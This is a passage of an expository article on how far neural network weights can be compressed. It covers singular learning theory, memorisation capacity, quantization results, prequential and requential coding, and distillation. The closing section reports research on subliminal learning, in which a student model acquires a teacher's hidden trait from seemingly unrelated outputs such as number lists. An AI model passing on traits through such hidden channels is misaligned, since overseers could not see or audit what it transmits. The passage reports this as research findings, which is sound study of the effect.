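Much larger savings may come from directions in which the weights can move a long way while the loss (the average penalty for wrong predictions) barely changes. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics associated with Sumio Watanabe, measures this freedom by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of that solution's. As ε shrinks,

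V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

apart from a slowly varying factor. The exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient. Naming one setting in a region of volume V takes about log₂(1/V) bits, so the cost of describing the network is roughly λ · log₂(1/ε) plus a constant.

If a model has two weights and its excess loss is w1² + w2², the good settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. The doubling network also has two weights, but its excess loss on inputs from 0 to 9 is proportional to (w1 + w2 − 2)². Its good settings form a strip along the line w1 + w2 = 2, with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. Making the tolerance ε 100 times smaller requires 6.6 extra bits for the disc and 3.3 for the strip.

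With d weights and no flat directions, λ is d/2. Flat directions lower λ, which saves more bits as the tolerance gets tighter. Reordering neurons multiplies the number of equally good regions, which changes only c, so it saves the same 43,250 bits at every tolerance. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes simplicity in this theory as a smaller λ, "not fewer parameters".

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects λ to description length, the length of a message that first specifies a model and then uses it to encode n data points. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, there is a code whose excess length over the ideal grows as λ · log n. For models without flat directions, the classical result is (d/2) · log n. A trained network with λ far below d/2 therefore has a much shorter description than its parameter count suggests. However, the proof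 relies on a catalogue of models that sender and receiver already share, and nobody knows how to build one for a large network.

They also tested whether λ predicts how well ordinary quantization works. They took Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved at different points in training, and rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, that multiplies perplexity by 1.65, which is a large increase. Over a large part of training, the number of levels needed rose linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of 0.98 or more. So what a network has learned affects how many bits each weight needs at a fixed loss tolerance, though the total size is still the bits per weight multiplied by the number of weights.

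This is encouraging but weaker evidence than the R² suggests. The theory predicts that the number of bits is linear in λ, but the experiment found a linear relationship for the number of levels, whose logarithm is the number of bits. Urdshals and colleagues also left some points out of the fits. λ rises steadily as most of the models train, so anything else that rises during training would correlate with it, and the plots against training step look much the same as the plots against λ. Low-rank factorisation gave a looser relationship, and the results for pruning were too irregular to compare.

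The estimates of λ are uncertain too. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true value for a large language model, and that the estimates shift with the settings of the sampling method and may be systematically wrong. The estimates are better evidence of which of two saved models is simpler than of how many bits either one needs.

### How much can a parameter hold?

Another approach is to train a network on more and more information until it can store no more. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of tokens. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can only memorise it, and its information content is known exactly. A thousand sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, contain 704,000 bits. They then calculated how many bits it would still take to encode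 the data using the trained model, and subtracted this from the data's total to get the amount the model had stored.

The amount of information the models stored rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so almost none of the added precision held usable information.

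Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that found about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for a small transformer learning random labels. These numbers measure how much a network stored under a particular training method, which depends on the architecture and the kind of data, so none of them applies to all neural networks.

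A network's storage capacity limits lossy compression. If a network holds 3.6 bits of random data per parameter, no file with 2 bits per parameter can preserve all of that data, whatever the encoding. That Llama-3-70B still works at 2 bits per parameter suggests that it holds less than its capacity, or that the tests don't measure what it lost. Qiu and colleagues favor the first explanation for modern models in general, saying that training typically stops far short of capacity.

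The figures also show the scale of the incompressibility argument. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion weights could memorise 3.6 gigabytes. That is much less than its 16-gigabyte file and a tiny fraction of its training text, but far more than a person could read in a lifetime.

### What average scores hide

A change in accuracy shows only the difference between the number of answers that compression spoils and the number it fixes. If 50 answers out of 1,000 go from right to wrong and another 50 go from wrong to right, the score stays the same although a tenth of the answers have changed. Prutianova and colleagues report that accuracy on PiQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 82.5% to 82.1% at 2 bits. Four answers in a thousand may have changed, or many more. In Koike-Akino's test on SmolLM2, some of the most likely next tokens changed despite a tiny average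 divergence, which is a reason to suspect that many more did.

Averages over several tests hide differences between them. The 2-bit Llama-3-70B lost 0.4 points on PiQA but 4.5 on ARC-challenge, a set of hard school science questions. Perplexity can be more misleading still, as other results from the same paper show:

| Version of Llama-3-70B | Bits per weight | Perplexity (lower is better) | PiQA | ARC-easy | ARC-challenge |
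|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 2.59 | 82.5% | 86.7% | 60.4% |
| QTIP | 2 | 4.97 | 57.1% | 35.2% | 28.0% |
| QuIP# codes, with added training | 2 | 5.33 | 81.1% | 83.7% | 54.6% |
| QTIP codes, with added training | 2 | 4.48 | 82.1% | 83.2% | 55.9% |

QTIP and QuIP# are two ways of encoding groups of weights. Plain QTIP adjusts each layer separately, while the added training adjusts whole blocks of layers together. Plain QTIP has better perplexity than the QuIP# version below it, but it does little better than guessing on the questions, while the QuIP# version stays close to the original. The gap is large enough that a fault in the evaluation could explain part of it. Still, anyone choosing between these two files by perplexity alone would have picked the one that did much worse on the questions.

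Even 8-bit models, which many engineers treat as safe, may lose some quality. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which a small reasoning model fell from 48.8% to 44.3% on mathematics, science and programming problems, although that test also rounded some of the numbers the model computes while running. They also cite LLM Arena, where people compare answers from two models, and where Llama 3.1 405B scored 1293 on coding questions at 16 bits and 1277 at 8 bits. They call this drop notable, but it means that people would prefer the 16-bit model about 52 times in 100.

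Rare inputs are the hardest to check. Suppose one token in a thousand concerns an obscure subject, and compression cuts the model's probability for the correct token to a quarter of its former value on that subject alone. The loss on those tokens rises by 2 bits, but the average loss rises by only 0.002 bits, too little to notice. Urdshals and colleagues point out that lossy compression is always relative to a chosen dataset, and that this choice implicitly determines which abilities are preserved. If a task has the heavy tail of rare cases that Lillicrap and Kording describe, a test set of ordinary text will contain few examples of each, and a compressed model could lose the ability to handle many of these cases and still pass.

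## How many bits does a trained model take if its training is sent instead of its weights?

A receiver who can repeat a network's training doesn't need its weights. The sender can transmit the training program, the data and the random seed, a number that fixes every "random" choice such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If training is deterministic once these are fixed, running the program again gives the same weights to the last digit. Therefore

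K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(seed) + c

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant. The bound is a case of a general rule that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state for any computation: running a program on an object adds at most the length of the program, plus a constant, to the object's complexity. Here the program is the training run. (Real training often isn't quite deterministic, because graphics chips may add numbers in a different order each time and round them differently. Engineers can force a fixed order, usually at some cost in speed.)

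This bound depends mainly on the size of the training data. It hardly depends on the number of weights, since making every layer twice as wide changes only a few digits in the code. A training program takes up a few kilobytes and a seed perhaps 64 bits, but the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 take up 1.2 billion bits uncompressed. The classifier that Blier and Ollivier cite has 428 million bits of raw weights, nearly three times less than the pictures, so the bound is useless for that network unless the receiver already has the pictures or the sender can compress them enough. When a program generates its own data, as AlphaGo Zero did, the data term disappears and the bound falls to kilobytes.

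### Sending the labels

Prequential coding (the word combines "predictive" and "sequential") reduces the cost of the data by using the network to compress them while it learns from them. Suppose the sender and the receiver both have a set of pictures, but only the sender has the labels. They agree on an architecture, starting weights, a training procedure and a seed. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained network's probabilities. Both parties then train their copies on that label, the sender encodes the second label using the updated probabilities, and so on. The copies stay identical throughout, so the receiver can always decode the next label. The total length is

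L_preq = Σ −log₂ p_(i−1)(y_i | x_i)

where x_i is the i-th picture, y_i is its label, and p_(i−1) is the network after training on the first i − 1 labels. A label to which the network gives probability 1/2 costs one bit, and one with probability 1/8 costs three.

Retraining after every label would take too long, so in practice people send labels in blocks. Here is an example with ten categories and four blocks of 1,000 labels:

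| Block | Labels the network has trained on | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.3 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 0.3 | 300 |

After 5,100 bits the receiver has all 4,000 labels, trains on them, and ends up with exactly the sender's weights. If the network has a million 32-bit weights, sending them directly would take 32 million bits, over 6,000 times as many.

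Those 5,100 bits pay for the labels as well as the network. Someone who already had the final network would need only 800 bits for the labels. The difference is the regret:

R = L_preq − L_final = 5,100 − 800 = 4,300 bits

Regret is the number of extra bits needed when starting without the trained network. The receiver needs all 5,100 bits to rebuild the network with this procedure, so the regret of 4,300 bits isn't the network's size. Finzi and colleagues also point out that the two totals are only upper bounds on the true complexities, so their difference isn't a bound on anything.

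Blier and Ollivier tested prequential coding in 2018 on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. Listing the labels without a model takes 199,000 bits, and the raw weights of a good classifier took more than 8.6 million. The prequential code took 4,100 bits, or about 0.07 per label, and the resulting network classified 99.5% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, the prequential code took 45,300 bits, compared with 166,000 for listing the labels without a model.

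They also tested an older approach, the variational code, which describes each weight only as precisely as the task requires. It took 22,200 bits on MNIST and 89,000 on CIFAR-10, even though its training directly minimises that length. The prequential result showed that the most accurate networks do compress their labels, and that the earlier codes were too inefficient to reveal it.

The 4,100 bits describe the network only to a receiver who already has the digit images. Uncompressed, those images take 376 million bits, about 90,000 times the length of the message. The receiver also needs the learning procedure. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, add the procedure's complexity to the prequential total and note that this extra term is close to zero for a short program such as gradient descent. That term would be enormous if the sender and receiver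 began with copies of a large pretrained model, since most of the information would already be in the starting weights.

### Is regret the size of the model?

If regret measures a model's complexity, a simple model is one that a network can learn from few examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to predict what a network will learn. Suppose a network can classify pictures by colour or by shape, and learning to use shape takes 4,000 more bits than learning to use colour but saves half a bit on every label. Shape gives the shorter total description once there are more than 8,000 examples, so a network biased towards short descriptions should switch from colour to shape at about that point.

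Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5, in images that also contained colours and watermarks correlated with the answer. They used prequential codes to estimate how many bits it takes to learn each cue, then calculated where the switches between cues should occur. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. This is good evidence that regret captures something that matters in training. It is less clear that this is description length, because regret itself measures how fast networks learn, and the experiment used it to predict what they learn first.

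Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, connect regret to the weights with a theorem. Imagine a catalogue of all the weight settings that a training procedure could produce from a fixed set of inputs as the labels vary, with the probability of each setting. For deterministic training, the theorem says that

E[R] ≥ H(θ | X)

where E[R] is the average regret and H(θ | X) is the average number of bits it takes to pick the trained weights θ out of the catalogue for inputs X. If some randomness remains in training, the right-hand side becomes the amount of information that the labels and the weights share.

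The theorem has a demanding condition. The trained network must give the training labels at least as high a probability as would somebody who inferred them from the catalogue and the finished weights. Networks that fit their data badly violate this condition, and so do networks whose weights almost uniquely identify the labels that produced them. There may be many of the second kind, because changing one label usually changes at least the last digits of some weight. At full precision, nearly every list of labels therefore leads to different weights, and somebody inferring the labels would be certain of them, whereas the network always gives them a probability slightly below 1. Yang and colleagues think it is typical for many lists of labels to lead to the same weights, but acknowledge that nobody can check the condition directly for a real network.

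The probabilities in the shared catalogue depend on how labels really relate to inputs, which is what the network is supposed to learn. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a receiver who knows nothing about the task could rebuild the weights from R bits.

Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of 0.92 between regret and the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's loss on new examples and on its training examples. Some of this correlation follows from how regret is defined. Regret compares the number of bits needed to encode labels before the network has trained on them with the number needed afterwards, so a network that does much better on examples it has seen will tend to have both a large gap and a large regret.

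Sending 1,000 random labels from ten categories while training a network on them takes about 3,300 bits. If the network memorises the labels, encoding them afterwards takes almost no bits, so its regret is about 3,300 bits. The weights do hold that information, but it doesn't help with new cases. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, therefore subtract the bits needed to encode an equal number of new labels, rather than the training labels. No network can do better than guess on new random labels, which again takes about 3,300 bits, so the excess is at most zero on average. Their measure is meant for fine-tuning, where sender and receiver start with the same pretrained model and the question is how much a small dataset has added to it.

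### Choosing among the student's own samples

Language models make prequential coding expensive. A classifier's pictures can be shared in advance, but a language model learns to predict the text itself, so the sender has to pay for all of it. Qiu and colleagues split the expected cost into two parts:

E[L_preq] = Σ H(X_t) + Σ E[KL(P* ‖ P_t)]

Here X_t is the batch of data at step t, H is its entropy (how unpredictable it is even for a perfect model), P* is the true distribution and P_t is the current network. The first sum keeps growing even if the network has nothing left to learn. A model trained on a billion coin flips learns only that heads and tails are equally likely, yet its prequential code is a billion bits long. For a language model with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, the prequential code was longer than the raw 32-bit weights.

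But the receiver doesn't need those particular coin flips, since any others would have taught the network the same thing. Requential coding, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, makes use of this freedom. It works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of a network called the student, and they agree on a training procedure and a seed.
2. The sender trains a second network, the teacher, on real data. The receiver never gets the teacher or the data.
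3. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches. Both parties have the seed, so their lists are the same.
4. The sender chooses a candidate by a rule that makes the choices follow the teacher's probabilities, and sends its number.
5. Both parties train their students on the chosen batch and return to step 3.

The simplest such rule is rejection sampling. Suppose the student answers "yes" and "no" with probability 1/2 each, while the teacher would give them 3/4 and 1/4. The sender goes down the student's list, accepting every "yes" and accepting each "no" with probability 1/3. The first accepted answer is then "yes" with probability 3/4, the same as the teacher's.

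With the more efficient rule that Qiu and colleagues use, each choice costs about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, so the whole message has length

L_req ≈ Σ KL(Q_t ‖ P_t)

where Q_t is the teacher at step t and P_t is the student. In the yes-or-no example the divergence is 0.19 bits. A batch of 1,000 independent answers would therefore take about 189 bits, plus at most 20 for overhead. Spelling out 1,000 particular answers in the student's code would take 1,000. When teacher and student agree, the first candidate on the list will do, so coin flips cost almost nothing.

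A good teacher stays slightly ahead of the student. If it gets too far ahead, each choice takes many bits to send, but if it isn't ahead at all, the student learns nothing. Qiu and colleagues average the teacher's weights over recent steps to remove noise that would otherwise take extra bits to send. They also occasionally reset the teacher to a copy of the student and train it on real data until it regains its earlier loss. The student isn't updated during this training, so no bits are added to the message, and the new teacher is usually closer to the student than the old one was.

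To find a suitable candidate, the sender must search through roughly 2^KL of them, which is about 10⁵⁷ for the 189-bit batch and far too many to be practical. Smaller batches make the search feasible, but each one adds overhead. Qiu and colleagues instead trained students directly on samples from the teacher, which is statistically equivalent, and added up the divergences. This took about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. Their results are therefore calculated message lengths, and they never transmitted a model this way. Decoding such a message would take only about as much computation as one ordinary training run.

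### Bigger models with shorter codes

The main comparison used three datasets: web text split into characters, web text split into the usual tokens, and small greyscale pictures with one token per pixel. The models had about 100 million parameters and trained on 2 billion tokens. The requential code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential one. All three students took fewer than 4 bits per parameter, which is about where quantization starts to do noticeable damage.

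Language models get roughly the best loss for a fixed amount of computation when trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. For models trained this way, the requential code takes about 1 bit per parameter, or a twentieth of a bit per token. This is well below the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found small models could memorise. Larger models take more bits in total but fewer per parameter.

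More surprisingly, Qiu and colleagues found that larger models needed shorter codes to reach the same loss. They trained models with 1.7 million to 247 million parameters on characters and pictures, and models with up to a billion parameters on ordinary text tokens. They then measured the code length each model needed to reach the smallest one's final loss. They also tested ensembles, in which several networks average their predictions. Ensembles of up to eight networks, each with 77 million parameters, took fewer bits to reach the loss of a single network than that network did, despite having up to eight times as many weights.

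This is probably because larger networks learn more from each example and so need less guidance from the teacher. A method that counts bits for each weight could not have revealed this effect.

Each figure is only an upper bound, so the comparison doesn't show that the larger models compute simpler functions. Decoding a large model also takes more computation. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the advantage, and that a sender might compress a small model further by using a large one to encode its training data. In the comparison, each large model also stops training early, when its loss matches the small model's. Full training would give it a lower loss and a longer code.

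If a model's description is much shorter than its training data, the model can't have memorised much of that data, and theorems turn this into a guarantee about its loss on new data. For a character-level model with 247 million parameters, the guarantee is that the loss on new text exceeds the training loss by at most 0.26 nats, or 0.38 bits, per character. Under the 20-token rule, the guarantee gets tighter as models grow, whereas one based on 4 bits per weight does not.

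### How much can a limited learner extract?

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so by this measure the weights of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that taught itself chess, contain almost no information, even though the system plays better than any human. Finzi and colleagues argue that the measure ignores what matters to anybody who can't run the training program for thousands of hours.

They propose epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, choose the one that minimises

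|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with that program. When the program minimizes their sum, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that still looks random to the observer. A sequence of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a repeating pattern has little of either.

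Elementary cellular automata are a good test because their rules are tiny. Each is a row of cells that are 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row 48 steps later. The models quickly learned rule 15, which is periodic. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random to them. On rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The programs that run these rules are almost the same length, so program length is a poor guide to how much a limited learner must store to predict the output.

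In another experiment with rule 54, some models could work out the intermediate steps one by one instead of jumping to the final state. They did worse than the others with little computing power but better above a certain threshold. At that threshold the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the models had learned the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly. This complicates Lillicrap and Kording's claim that a network's complexity comes mostly from the complexity of the world. The world here was a rule with eight entries, and the models that jumped ahead needed a long description only because they didn't have enough computing power to run it.

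Nobody knows a short program that generates natural data. With the same number of tokens and computing budget, web text had the highest estimated epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small pictures. More than 99% of the information in the pictures was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. Even in text, structure made up a tiny fraction of the information.

These estimates come from the best neural networks that Finzi and colleagues could find and encode, and some other kind of program might be shorter. They prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. But this lower bound grows very slowly, and the proof doesn't identify any such data. So nobody has proved that a good model of English must be long, even for an observer with limited computing time.

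### The recipe and what must be added to it

All the training-based codes use the recipe of objective, learning rule and architecture, and they differ in what the sender adds to it:

| What the sender transmits | What the receiver must already have | What the receiver gets | What drives the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Architecture | The network | Number of weights |
| Labels, by prequential code | Recipe, seed and inputs | The network and the labels | How surprising the labels are during training |
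| Text, by prequential code | Recipe and seed | The network and the text | Mostly the entropy of the text |
| Choices, by requential code | Recipe and seed | The student exactly, the teacher approximately | How far the teacher stays ahead of the student |

These codes count against the claim that a network's weights have no short description. At 1 bit per parameter, the exact description of the student's weights is one thirty-second the size of a file that stores each parameter in 32 bits. This result applies only to the student. Compressing an existing model this way requires using it as the teacher, and the student will only approximate it, as any distilled model does. The code may also be longer than necessary, because it includes bits for things the student learned early and later forgot.

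Lillicrap and Kording's claim about where the information comes from holds up better. For a billion-parameter language model, 1 bit per parameter is 125 megabytes, while the recipe takes a few kilobytes. If anything close to 125 megabytes is necessary, the recipe alone leaves out more than 99.9% of the description. But the model's 20 billion training tokens would fill roughly 80 gigabytes, so the student needs far less than the full dataset. A requential message is the sort of stand-in for the data that Lindsay wondered about, though it is unlikely to be the kind a neuroscientist would hope for.

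The message is a long series of numbers, each identifying one batch on a list that only the student at that step of training can generate. With half a million tokens in a batch, a typical number would have about 7,500 digits. Nobody could look up what the model knows about spaniels in the message, or even tell which numbers relate to dogs. The only way to use it is to run the whole training procedure, which produces a file of weights that is as hard to read as it was before.

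This is close to what Lillicrap and Kording predicted, since the shortest known descriptions of these networks specify the training recipe. But they also predicted that no other compact description would exist, and an upper bound can't establish that. A shorter code unrelated to training could still exist, and so could a longer one that people can read.

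## What does distillation compress?

Distillation drops the requirement to rebuild a network's weights. It trains a second network, called the student, to imitate the outputs of the first, called the teacher, on a chosen set of inputs. The student can be much smaller than the teacher or have a different architecture, because the training compares only their outputs. (Requential coding also trains a student from a teacher, and it counts the bits needed to specify that student exactly.)

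### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

In 2006 Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil wanted the accuracy of an ensemble without having to run one. They used ensembles with thousands of simple components to label new data, then trained a single small network on those labels. According to *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), the small network matched or outperformed its teacher.

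The form that most researchers now use dates from 2015. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in *Dark knowledge*, a set of slides on the method, advise readers to forget the ensemble's parameters and "focus on the function". A label for one of ten digits carries at most 3.3 bits. A teacher's probabilities carry more, because they show which wrong answers are nearly right. Many of them are too close to zero to affect training, so distillation evens them out with a temperature T:

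p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the teacher's raw score for category i. Setting T to 1 gives the ordinary probabilities. Here is what happens to a picture of a dog at T = 4, starting from probabilities in the slides:

| | Dog | Cat | Cow | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher at T = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| Teacher at T = 4 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

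From the last row, a student can learn that this dog looks more like a cow than like a car. The student minimises

L = α·L_label + (1 − α)·L_teacher

L_teacher = −T² Σ p_i log q_i

where p_i and q_i are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, and L_label is the usual penalty for wrong answers. With α = 0 the student only imitates. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

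On MNIST, a network with 1.3 million weights made 146 errors on the test digits after ordinary training. A larger network with 2.4 million weights and better training methods made 67. When the small network learned from the large one's probabilities as well as the labels, it made 74. Hinton and his co-authors also distilled ten speech-recognition networks into one. The single networks averaged 58.9% accuracy, the ensemble reached 61.1%, and the distilled network reached 60.8% at a tenth of the ensemble's size.

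Developers now use distillation widely for language models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) distinguishes hard-label distillation, where the student trains on text the teacher wrote, from soft-label distillation, where the student learns the teacher's probabilities for each next token. In the increasingly popular on-policy version, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for it.

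A student can be much smaller than its teacher. In January 2025, DeepSeek released students with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters that it had trained on text from R1, which has 671 billion. But the students were already language models before that training, so much of their ability came from earlier training on other data.

### Accuracy is not fidelity

A student can do a task well without closely copying its teacher. Accuracy is how often the student gives the right answer, while fidelity is how closely its outputs match the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right. Two classifiers that are each right 70% of the time can agree on from 40% to 100% of inputs.

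High agreement can also result from accuracy. Two networks that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of inputs, even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained some students on a different teacher as a control. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

In some of Stanton and colleagues' experiments, the teacher was a single network and the student had exactly the same architecture, so the student could have matched the teacher perfectly by having the same weights. With LeNet-5, a small early network for reading digits, distillation worked as people expect, and teacher and student gave the same answer on over 99% of test images. With ResNet-56, a much deeper network, and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, agreement on new photographs stayed below 80% even after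 the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the distillation set. The student was sometimes more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it had not copied the teacher exactly.

The student disagreed with the teacher partly because it had too few distillation images to determine its answers on other images. But often it didn't match the teacher even on the images it trained on. A smaller network, ResNet-20, agreed with its teacher on 79% of its training images after 300 passes through them and 83% after 5,000.

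Stanton and colleagues then started students at points on a line from random weights to the teacher's final weights. Students that started a quarter of the way or less toward the teacher got stuck in a poor solution, while those that started three eighths of the way reached nearly 100% agreement with it. So weights that closely copied the teacher existed, but ordinary training couldn't find them. For the incompressibility argument, this means that a student's failure to match its teacher isn't evidence that the teacher's function needs a bigger network.

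In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied how much data the student gets. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, students reached 35.4% accuracy from labels and 60.8% from a teacher that had trained on the full set. With all the images, they reached 74.4% and 76.5%. Spreading a little probability evenly over the wrong answers improved accuracy by less than a percentage point at any amount of data, so the benefit comes from the information about the categories in the teacher's probabilities.

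Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that students with larger gains in accuracy agreed more with their teachers, though never perfectly, and concluded that fidelity matters more than the 2021 results suggested. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a large gain in accuracy tends to raise agreement whether or not the student has copied anything peculiar to its teacher. For example, if the teacher is right on 74% of pictures, a student that is right on 35% can agree with it on at most 61%, while one that is right on 61% can agree on up to 87%. They compared each student's fidelity with that of a student trained on labels, but this doesn't remove the effect, because the label-trained student is also less accurate.

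### What a good student proves

If a student is 90% accurate and its file takes s bits, then about s bits, plus a description of the architecture, are enough to specify a function with 90% accuracy. Reaching that accuracy therefore doesn't require as many weights as a large teacher has. But those bits describe the student's function, not the teacher's.

To describe the teacher's answers, a sender would have to add corrections wherever the two networks differ. Suppose the receiver has the student and a set of inputs. If the student agrees with the teacher on a fraction f of them and there are C categories, a simple code for the corrections takes

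−f·log₂(f) − (1 − f)·log₂(1 − f) + (1 − f)·log₂(C − 1)

bits per input. The first two terms mark where the networks differ, and the last gives the teacher's answer there. At 77% agreement and 100 categories, this comes to 2.3 bits, compared with 6.6 for listing the teacher's answers without a student. At 99% agreement and ten categories, it is 0.11 bits instead of 3.3. A better code might use the student's own uncertainty to guess where the teacher will differ, so these are upper bounds.

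The total length of the corrections grows with the number of inputs, while the teacher's file stays the same size. If the student's file is 10 million bits shorter than the teacher's, corrections at 2.3 bits per picture use up the saving after about 4.3 million pictures. After that, sending the teacher takes fewer bits. So a student is a short description of its teacher's behaviour only to the extent that the two agree, and only on inputs where someone has compared them.

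Distillation doesn't describe the teacher's weights. A student that learned "multiply by 2" from the doubling network wouldn't show how the teacher splits the 2, or that the teacher has a third weight.

The student might not use the same internal steps as its teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that image classifiers distilled only from a teacher's outputs represented pictures more like the teacher did than classifiers trained on labels did. In language models, distillation often produced less resemblance than ordinary training. Researchers have to test separately for any similarity in mechanism.

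### Outside the distillation inputs

Students sometimes do well on inputs that distillation left out. Hinton and his co-authors removed every 3 from the MNIST images used for distillation. After they raised the student's bias toward answering "3" by a suitable amount, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The student had learned which strokes look like part of a 3 from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. A student trained only on 7s and 8s got 87% of all digits right after a similar adjustment. These adjustments, however, required information from outside the distillation set.

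Other substitutes break down on new inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to close brackets correctly in strings such as ([]){}. The training strings had 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. They then simplified the step that finds the matching open bracket, keeping only the main directions of variation in the numbers that the network compares.

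With only four directions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's, so someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handled them.

A different simplification, which restricted the network's attention to the single highest-scoring bracket, led to the opposite mistake. The simplified network matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it did slightly better.

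Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models that complete computer code. They trained the models on Java and simplified one attention head (a unit that looks up earlier parts of the text) at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst result came from simplifying a head that helps repeat names from earlier in the program, which cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java showed no clear gap.

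A likely reason is that these methods keep whatever varies most on ordinary inputs, and a feature that varies little on those may be essential on others. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a small example, a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When only two directions of its internal activity were kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was at chance with fewer than four.

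Friedman and colleagues altered copies of the original networks rather than training students, so their results apply to distillation only by analogy. But their simplified models kept nearly all of the original weights, and there is less reason to expect a student that starts from unrelated weights to behave like its teacher on inputs that neither training nor testing covered.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

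In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from outputs that seem unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. The clearest demonstration uses a classifier with ten outputs for the digits and a few spare outputs that have no meaning. The teacher trains on digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student begins with the teacher's initial weights and trains only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise, so it never sees a digit, a label or any of the teacher's digit outputs.

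Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, and the student classified 75.2% of real digits correctly. A student with different initial weights got 9.5%, about chance.

A simplified case in which each network takes one small training step shows why the initial weights matter. Let Δ be the change that learning digits made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that records how much each spare output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's spare outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

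δ = η·JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ·δ = η·|JΔ|²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the direction the teacher moved, and that direction improves digit recognition. If the networks start from different weights, the gap between their outputs mostly reflects the different starting points, and the guarantee disappears.

Over the many steps of real training, the effect is faint but persistent. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that the student's steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. Their students averaged 55% accuracy on digits. When they removed the helpful part of each step, the students matched the teacher's spare outputs on the noise used for distillation just as well as before, but their accuracy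 on digits fell to 10%.

In the language-model version, researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, fine-tune a copy of the original model on the rest, and ask the copy for its favourite animal. Li and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion parameters chose cats 91.1% of the time after this training, compared with 2.9% when the numbers came from a teacher without that instruction.

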